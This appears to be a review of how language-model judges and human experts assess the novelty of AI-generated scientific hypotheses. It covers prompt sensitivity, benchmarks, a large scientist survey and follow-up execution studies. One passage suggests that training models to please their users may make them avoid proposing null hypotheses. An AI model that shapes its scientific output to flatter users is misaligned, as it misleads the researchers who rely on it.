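| No prior equivalent | The same sponge, rinsed with lemon juice | Search the literature and compare the closest papers |
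| A contribution specialists call original | The vinegar sponge itself, when its inventors first proposed it | Ask a model for the opinion a reviewer would give |

The first proposal restates the published idea in other words. The second, the lemon juice, is far from any paper on water treatment and may have no published equivalent, but few chemists would call it a contribution. SciMON's similarity threshold measured novelty as this kind of distance from existing papers.

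When a program searches for earlier versions of an idea, one matching paper is enough to show that the idea is old, but finding none may only mean that the program looked in the wrong place or used the wrong terms. Scoop-Check, a tool in *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), makes the comparison more explicit. It splits a claim of novelty into the framing of the problem, the mechanism, the key insight and the field of application, then compares each part with the papers it retrieves. This would show that the lemon juice proposal differs from the published sponge only in a detail of the mechanism, though someone would still have to decide whether that detail matters.

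A proposal can also be novel without being good. When Zhao and colleagues had model judges compare proposals from several systems, the judges found GPT-5.5's very novel but scored them much lower on quality. The paper calls this pattern "novel-but-empty".

In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the earlier work that each of 50 model-written research documents resembled. Evaluators usually ask experts how novel a generated idea seems. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without crediting the source. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching such copying. The sample is small and the models are old, so the 24% may not hold for current systems. The instruction to look for a source probably matters more than the figure, since experts who are asked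 only for an impression may never search for earlier work.

### A controlled test of novelty judges

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested how well language models judge novelty in the fourth sense, and how much their answers depend on how the question is asked. The study started with papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. For example, one reviewer called a proposal "extremely close to NEAT", an existing method. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

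A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counted as less novel if most of its reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected it with ratings in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones.

The researchers built two test sets. The human-only set pairs each novel paper with a less novel one from the same area. The human-plus-generated set pairs the same 154 novel papers with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of a research area and an instruction to generate a novel idea. The judges saw abstracts with the experimental results removed, a precaution ResearchBench does not take.

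The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Their training data ended before the submission deadline. In the standard set-up, the prompt defined novelty and warned against giving credit for merely combining common methods. Each judge compared a pair three times in each order, to offset position bias, and an even split counted as a tie. The researchers also had the judges rate ideas one at a time, as novel or not. The researchers then varied one design choice at a time: the prompt, the amount of reasoning, the number of verdicts combined, the format of the ideas, or whether the judge also saw related papers.

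With the standard prompt, the judges were right on 80% to 87% of the human-only pairs, counting a tie as half right. This probably overstates how well they recognise novelty, because the novel papers also had the highest ratings in their areas and the others had the lowest. A judge that responded to general quality rather than novelty would also do well.

### The effect of a small change in the prompt

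Three of the alternative prompts are short and differ by only a few words. In the first, the judge reads that reviewers for a top AI conference judged one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and has to pick the one they judged novel. The second doesn't mention the reviewers, and the judge has to pick the novel idea. The third mentions the reviewers again, but the judge has to pick the idea they judged *more* novel. The table gives accuracy on the human-plus-generated pairs, with ties counted as half right. The last column shows results for the standard prompt plus five abstracts of related papers for each idea.

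| Judge | Standard prompt | "Judged novel" | "Novel" | "Judged more novel" | Standard with related papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% | 71.8% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 62.0% | 77.6% |
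| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% | 62.7% | 76.3% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect with the first short prompt and slightly worse than a coin toss with the second. The drop is 52.6 percentage points if ties count as failures, as they do in the main results of Sternlicht and colleagues. Between the two prompts, it changed its verdict on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%).

They describe this change as deleting the sentence about reviewers, but it also changes "judged as novel" to "novel" in the question. Mentioning reviewers can't explain the benefit by itself, because the "judged more novel" prompt also mentions them, and GPT-5.4 gets only 62.7% with it.

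The "judged novel" prompt helped only when one of the two ideas came from a model. On human-only pairs, no judge's accuracy moved by more than 1.3 points from the standard prompt. The prompt may lead judges to look for the idea that resembles a real conference paper, which is always the right answer in this set. To check whether wording could explain the shifts, the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The first prompt still helped every judge, and the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy even more. So the substance of an idea, not just its prose style, can reveal where it came from. Opus 4.6's score of 100% with the "judged novel" prompt is therefore weak evidence that it recognises novelty perfectly.

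The same prompt change could also help one judge and harm another. When the judges rated ideas singly, removing the warnings about trivial combinations raised GPT-5.4's score on human papers by 10.0 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7. The human-only pairs were also a poor guide to which judge was more stable. On those pairs, switching from the first short prompt to the second lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about seven, counting ties as failures. But on the pairs with generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was by far the less stable judge.

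More reasoning helped the judges little. They did at most seven points worse with low reasoning than with high, and some did better. Giving the judges related papers produced statistically significant gains of up to 16 points, but only for some of them.

### Why wrong labels would not rescue the judges

The evidence of instability doesn't depend on knowing which idea in a pair is really more novel. If two prompts lead a judge to different verdicts on the same pair, at most one verdict can be right. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of pairs that the judge gets wrong with each prompt, and d the share on which the verdicts differ. Then

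e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

Because d is 55.8%, GPT-5.4 must be wrong on at least 27.9% of the pairs under one of the two prompts, whatever the true labels are.

This reasoning assumes that the two prompts mean the same thing, which is not quite true. Reviewers can call an old idea novel, so "which is novel?" and "which did reviewers judge novel?" could have different correct answers. Sternlicht and colleagues concede that their prompts are not equivalent, but argue that a developer could reasonably choose any of them for the same purpose. Accuracy can also change when the question stays the same. Removing the warnings about trivial combinations lowered every judge's accuracy on the pairs with generated ideas by 4.9 to 13.3 points.

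The accuracy figures do depend on the labels, and the labels for the generated ideas are weak. Nobody reviewed most of these ideas. The researchers assumed that each was less novel than the highly rated paper it was paired with, because an older model had written it in one attempt with no access to the literature. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. The sample was deliberately hard, with 25 pairs that Opus 4.6 had got wrong and five controls. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

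That supports the assumption well, but it rests on one person's opinion, and a specialist may already have seen some of the accepted papers. A perfect result on 30 randomly chosen pairs would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, but these pairs were mostly the suspicious ones, so the true rate is probably lower. The assumption becomes riskier with stronger generators, which are more likely to produce something original.

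Developers usually want a judge to compare two idea-generating systems, a task for which there are no labels. The researchers imitated this by pairing ideas from a stronger model with ideas from a weaker one in the same family. Changing only the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 points. So if one system appears ten points more novel than another, the prompt may account for the whole difference.

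### How retrieved papers mislead a judge

Giving a judge the relevant literature can make its verdict worse. Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases in which adding papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found that the judge overestimated novelty in some and underestimated it in others.

In one case, both the reviewers and the unaided judge considered a combination of two concepts novel. The search then returned papers that presented each concept separately, and the judge dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". It treated evidence that the parts were old as evidence that the combination was old. If hypotheses are mostly recombinations, as MOOSE-Chem assumes, a judge that does this could reject almost any of them. For example, it would count earlier papers on neural networks and on the chain rule as evidence that backpropagation was not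 novel.

The other case went the opposite way. Without retrieval, the judge correctly described a less novel idea as "a broad composition of known components". After reading five abstracts that did not contain the same composition, it decided that the idea appeared novel relative to the work provided. It treated the composition's absence from five abstracts as evidence of its absence from the literature, and this overrode its prior knowledge. The prompt may have encouraged this, because the version with retrieval defines novelty "in relation to the provided related work". The second verdict could even be correct under that definition, but whether an idea is novel relative to five abstracts is much less useful to know.

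These are selected failures, so they don't show how often each mistake happens. In the table above, related papers helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 considerably.

To see whether better search would solve the problem, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, unlimited web searches. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 when rating ideas one at a time. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel", so a judge can't do well by giving every idea the same answer. Opus 4.6 with five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. But the researchers didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol without the search tool, so the comparison doesn't show whether searching helped or hurt that model.

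The search also excluded everything published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the submission deadline, to keep judges from finding the submitted papers themselves. Reviewers could therefore have objected to an idea because of a paper from that summer that no judge could find. This would matter most for the human-only set, where the labels come from what reviewers knew.

Purpose-built checkers did worse than plain prompts. The Idea Novelty Checker collects papers with several kinds of search, ranks them, and compares the idea with the top ten. The checker from AI-Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects, runs up to ten rounds of search before giving a verdict. Whether the underlying model was Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, the cheapest prompted judge beat both checkers by 8 to 29 points of macro-F1, at as little as 1/32 of the cost. Four of the researchers had helped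 build the Idea Novelty Checker, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

### Other tests of novelty judgement

Most large tests use ideas that people wrote but differ in what they accept as the right answer. RINoBench, from 2026, contains 1,381 machine learning ideas, each with related papers and a human novelty score from 1 to 5. NovBench, also from 2026, compares models' assessments with what peer reviewers wrote.

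In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) ran six commercial models on RINoBench. The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 15.1 to 17.1 out of 100. Random guessing among five equally common scores would give about 20, and somewhat less if some scores are rarer than others, so the models may have done no better than chance on this measure. Five of the six never correctly identified an idea that deserved a 1 or a 5, and most of their answers were 3s and 4s. Models of the same generation did much better with Sternlicht and colleagues, partly because choosing between a highly rated paper and a rejected one is easier than this task.

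The models' written reasons were better than their scores. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned about 80% of the overlaps with earlier work that human experts had listed, and 69% of the new aspects. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models hold a more accurate view than they express. Their method tries to extract it in three steps:

1. An open model reasons about an idea's novelty in words, without giving a number.
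2. The program stops the model at the end of its reasoning and takes the list of numbers that represents its internal state. A simple classifier, trained on human scores, predicts the novelty category from that list.
3. The program adds the predicted category to the model's text, and the model writes its justification to match.

This improved macro-F1 by a relative average of 22.30% over the best competing method for each model, but the highest score was only 25.2. It is unclear how much the reasoning contributes. Averaged over the nine models, the classifier scored 22.3 when it used the last step of the reasoning and 20.0 when it used the first. Much of the signal was therefore available once the model had processed the idea and its related papers, before it began reasoning. The method needs access to a model's internal state, so users of commercial models can't apply it.

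Miri Liu and ChengXiang Zhai avoid human labels in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026). They change the collection of earlier papers and check whether a paper's novelty score changes in the right direction. Adding the paper itself to the collection should lower its score, while removing the papers it cites should not. These tests can reveal a measure that doesn't take the literature into account. But a measure could pass them all and still give scores that differ from specialists' judgments, because the tests don't check whether it can distinguish an idea that is merely new from a real contribution.

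### Work that no search can find

A literature search covers only what people have published, and a dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows what that can leave out. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours. The accompanying paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, found in large viruses that infect bacteria. Beside the enzyme's gene are a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Biologists already knew of the enzyme,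 but Anthropic presented its association with the repeats and the partner gene as new.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team found the enzyme system first. He told The New York Times that they had studied it for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on what users typed, and that the company's molecular biologists could not see those records.

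Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre also told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

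Both sides could be right about novelty, because Anthropic's statement is about published work and Mestre's claim is about who noticed the pattern first. The Copenhagen work remains unpublished, so even a perfect search of the literature on 22 September would have found nothing to contradict Anthropic, and outsiders can't yet compare the two findings. Swanson and Smalheiser's rule of counting only evidence in print helps researchers decide which links to investigate, but it also can't establish that nobody has had an idea before.

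Specialists also differed over how much the finding contributes. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called it "genuinely intriguing". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents had shown real judgement about what mattered in the data, but told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### Using a novelty judge with care

A judge's most useful output is the closest earlier paper and an explanation of how the idea differs from it. A scientist can check that in a few minutes, but can't check a bare score of 4 out of 5. For a single hypothesis, it also helps to ask people in the field whether anyone is already working on it, since a program can't find that out from papers.

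To compare two systems, a developer should use several reasonable prompts and judges from more than one company, choose them before seeing the results, and report the range of results. If different prompts favor different systems, the comparison hasn't shown which system's hypotheses are more novel. Averaging all the verdicts would hide that disagreement.

Good performance on human papers did not carry over to generated ideas, so the judges also need to be tested on generated ideas, preferably from the systems being compared. The professor's 30 comparisons took about five hours, so a modest check is feasible. Choosing pairs on which the judges disagree makes better use of an expert's time, but only a random sample can give an overall error rate.

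Finally, the way ties are counted can change the result. Opus 4.6 judged up to 35% of pairs to be ties in some set-ups, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than half. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, prefers system A in 40 and system B in ten, and calls the rest ties. A's win rate is 80% if the developer drops the ties, 65% if each tie counts as half a win, and 40% if ties stay in the total but don't count as wins. Unless the number of ties is also reported, readers can't tell that the judge had no preference in half of the pairs.

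## Asking scientists to judge

Developers check automatic judges against expert opinion, so it matters how experts rate hypotheses and how reliable their ratings are. In the best-known early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The raters found the model's ideas more novel but somewhat less feasible. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the model's advantage disappeared when experts carried out the ideas.

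That study covered one field and one generation of models. A much larger survey in 2026 asked scientists in other fields about hypotheses on their own research.

### The survey

For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's hypotheses, its central puzzle and some factual context. Twenty-six models, all from 2025 or earlier, then read the context and puzzle and proposed as many hypotheses as the paper contained. Nineteen were ordinary chat models and seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

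The researchers built a filter to keep the authors' hypotheses out of the prompt. GPT-4.1 rephrased each of 1,000 hypotheses in 20 ways, and a cosine similarity threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rephrasings. The researchers then discarded any context or puzzle containing a sentence above that threshold. Two annotators checked 300 of the remaining cases. One thought that 92% gave no clue to the direction of the authors' hypotheses, and the other put the figure at 82%. Nearly all the disputed cases were questions about how to achieve a goal, such as clearing out the damaged tumour cells that survive chemotherapy, so they revealed the desired effect but not the treatment.

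The filter is a useful precaution, but it compares one sentence at a time, so it could miss an answer spread over several sentences. It could also miss one part of the answer, like the absorption mechanisms in the quasicrystal example.

The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (6%) took part. Each received five hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue them. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

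Bao and colleagues chose five hypotheses that differed clearly from each other, rather than sampling at random. This made the hypotheses easier to judge but may have given unusual ideas more weight. The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses on these scales, so the survey, unlike the 2024 study, can't show whether experts consider model ideas better or worse than human ones.

### Predicting that nothing will happen

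A hypothesis can predict that something has no effect. Bao and colleagues call this a substantive null hypothesis if the researchers expect no effect, to distinguish it from the routine "no difference" hypothesis that a statistical test tries to reject. In one example, the puzzle is how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party over six months. The human researchers predicted no effect because they thought hostility between parties rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more posts from the other side would reduce hostility. OpenAI's o3 predicted that they would reduce it in weak partisans and increase it in strong ones.

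Scientists predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the papers, but nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had predicted no effect, none of the 26 models did. The gap remained when the researchers gave the models each paper's introduction, and when they repeated the test on journal articles from 2026.

The exact rates are uncertain because a program identified the null hypotheses. It was 99.5% accurate in testing, or about five errors per thousand, but there were only about eight null hypotheses per thousand papers. If most of its errors were false alarms, they could account for all the null hypotheses it found among the models' answers. But false alarms should be about as common among human hypotheses, so the gap between people and models would remain.

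Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid null hypotheses because journals publish few negative results. Training models to please their users could also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. In two of the three model families tested, the version trained to follow instructions proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses than the base version. In the third, it proposed 3% more.

Another cause may be the prompt, which specified "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses. A model that has learned that negative results are hard to publish could reasonably leave them out. The researchers' robustness checks changed the background and the models, but not this instruction.

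They also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that mention no null results had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT. The rise is consistent with scientists increasingly using models to choose hypotheses, but the data don't show which scientists used a model or what they used it for.

Models can report that an effect is missing even if they rarely predict it. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In 68% of the 552 abstracts with negative results, the agents wrongly treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. People make this mistake about as often. Bao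 and colleagues cite a review of three leading psychology journals in which researchers drew the same conclusion from 72% of the non-significant findings in their abstracts.

### How closely model judges match scientists

Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, using the same instructions. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The models put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

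A correlation of 0.35 is low, but the highest achievable correlation is unknown. Each scientist rated a different set of hypotheses, so the survey didn't measure how well scientists agree with each other. If the correlation between two scientists' ratings is r, a judge that perfectly captured their shared opinion would have a correlation of √r with either of them. If r were 0.3, for example, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.55. Newer judges may also do better, as GPT-6 Astra did in the InsightPro test.

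In a separate test on 5,000 puzzles, two of the judges also rated the authors' hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The two sets of hypotheses scored nearly the same on feasibility and probability.

Bao and colleagues point out that no expert rating in their study supports this preference. But none contradicts it either, because the scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses for novelty. The reviewers in the 2024 study rated both human and model ideas, and they also found the model's more novel. The prompt in the survey told models to be creative and propose ideas that had not appeared in the literature, so some of the difference may be real, though the judges may be overstating it.

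### Training a model on the ratings

A reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that people prefer. Bao and colleagues trained one from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They converted each scientist's ratings into pairs by comparing the first hypothesis with the second, the second with the third, and so on, leaving out ties. Because the same person rated both hypotheses in a pair, it doesn't matter whether that person is generous or harsh. Five hypotheses give four such pairs, but ten pairs are possible. When the researchers used all ten, the model reached about 90% accuracy on its training data but less than 60% on new data.

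The model gives each hypothesis separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. Training adjusts these scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and an extra term for the size of the preference. For each quality, it tries to minimise the loss

L = −ln σ(Δ − λm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Δ is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other one, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap matters. Suppose a scientist rates two hypotheses 8 and 5 for novelty, so m is 3, and the model scores the first one higher by 2, so Δ is 2. If λ is 0, the loss is 0.13, and the model learns little more from this pair. If λ is 1, the loss is 1.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

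The table shows how often several methods agreed with a scientist's preference on pairs not in the training data. The first two rows use the same judge, the version of o4-mini that searches the web. Skywork is an existing reward model trained on general human preferences.

| Method | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, rating each hypothesis separately | 41% | 55% | 43% |
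| o4-mini, choosing between the two | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Skywork | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| New reward model for biology | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| New reward model for social science | 62% | 67% | 64% |

Bao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27% over the strongest existing methods. That figure appears to be the biology model's average relative gain over Skywork, a difference of about 14 percentage points. The biology model leads o4-mini by only three to eight points when o4-mini chooses between the hypotheses directly. The researchers discount those choices because they changed when the question was reworded, a weakness also found in other novelty judges. The comparison is also rough because the biology model's figures cover only biology.

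The researchers also compared their models with human reviewers. In reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, one set of reviewers agreed with another about which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This shows how much experts disagree, but it is not a fair test of whether the reward model judges better than an expert. Different people reviewed the two papers in each pair, so one harsh reviewer could reverse the order. The reward model had the easier task of predicting one person's preferences, and its prompt included that person's own hypotheses.

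The model learned to distinguish the three qualities. A version trained only on novelty predicted feasibility with 41% to 49% accuracy, depending on the field, so it tended to choose the hypothesis that the scientist considered less feasible.

### Do scientists favour the familiar?

The scientists in the survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. When cosine similarity rose by 0.1, the probability rating rose by about 0.34 points and the feasibility rating by 0.23, while the novelty rating fell by 0.32. Willingness depended much more on probability than on novelty. Overall, the 0.1 increase in similarity raised willingness by roughly 0.23 points on the nine-point scale.

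Some of this preference may be good judgement, because the scientists knew how their own studies had turned out. If the data supported their hypothesis, they had good reason to think a similar one was likely to be true.

A reward model trained on these ratings could still favour familiar ideas. Because its prompt includes the scientist's own hypotheses, it could learn to rate similar ideas higher for probability and feasibility. It should also learn to rate them lower for novelty, so the overall effect depends on how a developer combines the three scores. In the scientists' own decisions, a one-point increase in probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A developer who copied those weights would usually favour the familiar hypothesis.

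A baseline would help show what the reward model has learned. It would predict the scientist's preferences using only each hypothesis's similarity to the scientist's own. Bao and colleagues tested similarity to the background, but not similarity to the scientist's hypothesis. If the baseline did nearly as well as the reward model, the model would be of little use to a scientist who doesn't have a hypothesis yet.

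The scientists also knew that models had written the hypotheses. Highly cited scientists rated novelty, feasibility and probability about the same as others did, but they were slightly less willing to pursue the ideas, by about 0.16 points between the top and bottom of a field's citation ranking. Bao and colleagues describe this as a reluctance that the quality of the ideas doesn't explain. It might have nothing to do with AI, since a senior scientist with years of planned work may turn down anyone's suggestions. Including hypotheses from other scientists, without naming the source, would have separated reluctance about AI from reluctance about other people's ideas in general.

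The scientists who replied may also not represent everyone invited. They resembled the other invited scientists in age, publications, citations and previous work involving AI. But scientists who were curious about AI may still have been more likely to reply, and the researchers did not measure this curiosity directly.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

A list of good hypotheses is less useful if they are all similar, and findings differ on how varied models' ideas are. Bao and colleagues converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers and measured how far, and in which direction, it departed from its background. The chat models' hypotheses clustered together, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were more varied and did not differ significantly in spread from the human authors' hypotheses.

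This doesn't establish that reasoning models are as varied as people. The researchers note that a non-significant difference may only mean that the measurement is imprecise. They ran equivalence tests on three of their other findings but don't report one for this. Their human figure also measures variety across papers by different authors, not how many different answers a scientist would get by asking several colleagues about one problem.

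The "hypothesis hivemind" experiment in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* is closer to that situation. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers, half in materials science and half in biology. For each paper, each model gave ten answers proposing new hypotheses to extend the work. In materials science, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 between answers from the same model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. In biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

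The researchers also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For ten answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 10 if they are all completely different. In materials science, ten answers from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. In biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1, so in both fields using ten models instead of one added the equivalent of less than one distinct idea.

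These scores probably understate the variety. The Vendi score is

exp(−Σ vᵢ ln vᵢ)

where the vᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the answers, divided by the number of answers. If every pair among ten answers has a similarity of 0.64, the score is about 3.8, so it mostly restates the average similarity. Answers about the same paper will share many terms whatever they propose. Bao and colleagues found that similarity fell substantially when they removed the part that came from the shared background. The main hivemind results also include no human comparison, so ten scientists might not have scored much higher.

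In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that people and models propose. They took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to each one. For each set of earlier papers, nine models read the titles and abstracts and each proposed an idea. Another model classified every idea by the gap it addressed and the method it used, with seven categories for each.

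Connecting separate lines of work was the main aim of 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. The human ideas also addressed a wider variety of gaps, with a normalised entropy of 0.926, compared with 0.550 to 0.758 for the models. This measure is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. Individually, the models' ideas were not necessarily weaker. For identifying a precise problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3, about the same as the human papers' 2.56.

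The instructions probably explain part of the difference. They told the models to look for research gaps across the papers provided, which encourages proposals that connect those papers. The human authors had no such instruction. Systems built on recombination, like MOOSE-Chem, may encourage the same habit. The result doesn't contradict the recombination assumption, though, since backpropagation also combines existing ideas, but does so to solve a training problem rather than to connect two fields.

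These findings and those of Bao and colleagues can both be true. A model might suggest linking two groups of papers about batteries, then two about gut bacteria. A measure based on the text would show variety because the subjects are far apart, even though the model made the same kind of proposal both times. Reasoning may not prevent this, since GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before answering, had the lowest entropy for the gaps addressed.

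A varied set of ideas may also miss the ones that scientists pursue. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), groups of agents reached on average only 18% of the human level at matching human researchers' ideas. The variety of the papers the agents cited differed about threefold between methods of generating ideas, but how well the agents matched human research hardly changed. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest quality ratings, so a good match is not a reliable sign of quality.

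The experiment with 936 agents compared finished research rather than proposals. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. Both claims need qualification. Two Gemini models gave scores out of ten to 202 of the agents' studies and to matching human preprints. According to Maier, the agents scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty, but their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory.

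The novelty gap was much wider in continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In this field, 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. But major conferences, which favour such contributions, had accepted all the human papers, while the agents' studies had gone through no such selection. The preprints are a fairer comparison, although no scientists rated them.

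The way agents share results can also reduce the variety of their ideas. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early high-scoring idea instead of exploring others.

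## Checking hypotheses against later results

A scientist who rates a hypothesis is guessing what a test would show. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, as one did in November 2026 for AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s. No such checker exists for a hypothesis about a drug or a catalyst, because reasoning with no mistakes in it can still lead to a false conclusion about the world. Someone has to try the idea, wait for other researchers to try it, or compare it with data.

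### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed up their earlier study, in which reviewers had rated a model's research ideas as more novel than human ones. They randomly assigned one idea each to 43 researchers. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers had three months to carry out their ideas, spent about 100 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares the papers' average scores, out of 10, with those the same ideas had received as proposals.

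| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four qualities and finished behind on all four. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The final differences are less certain, because none is statistically significant when each idea counts once. Three become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. The study therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better.

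Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the proposal reviewers had mostly overlooked.

The researchers who carried out the ideas could change experimental details but not the central method. The model had often proposed hiring experts or native speakers to judge the results, and in six projects the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. They made no such change to the human ideas. The substitution may have lowered the scores of the model's ideas, but the main result held when Si and colleagues left those six projects out.

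Researchers given a model's idea spent less time on it than the other group, 94 hours compared with 113, but were somewhat more familiar with the topic. Reviewers gave both groups nearly identical marks for code quality and for following the original idea, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the result. Another 23 people started but did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the result may not carry over to chemistry or to newer models.

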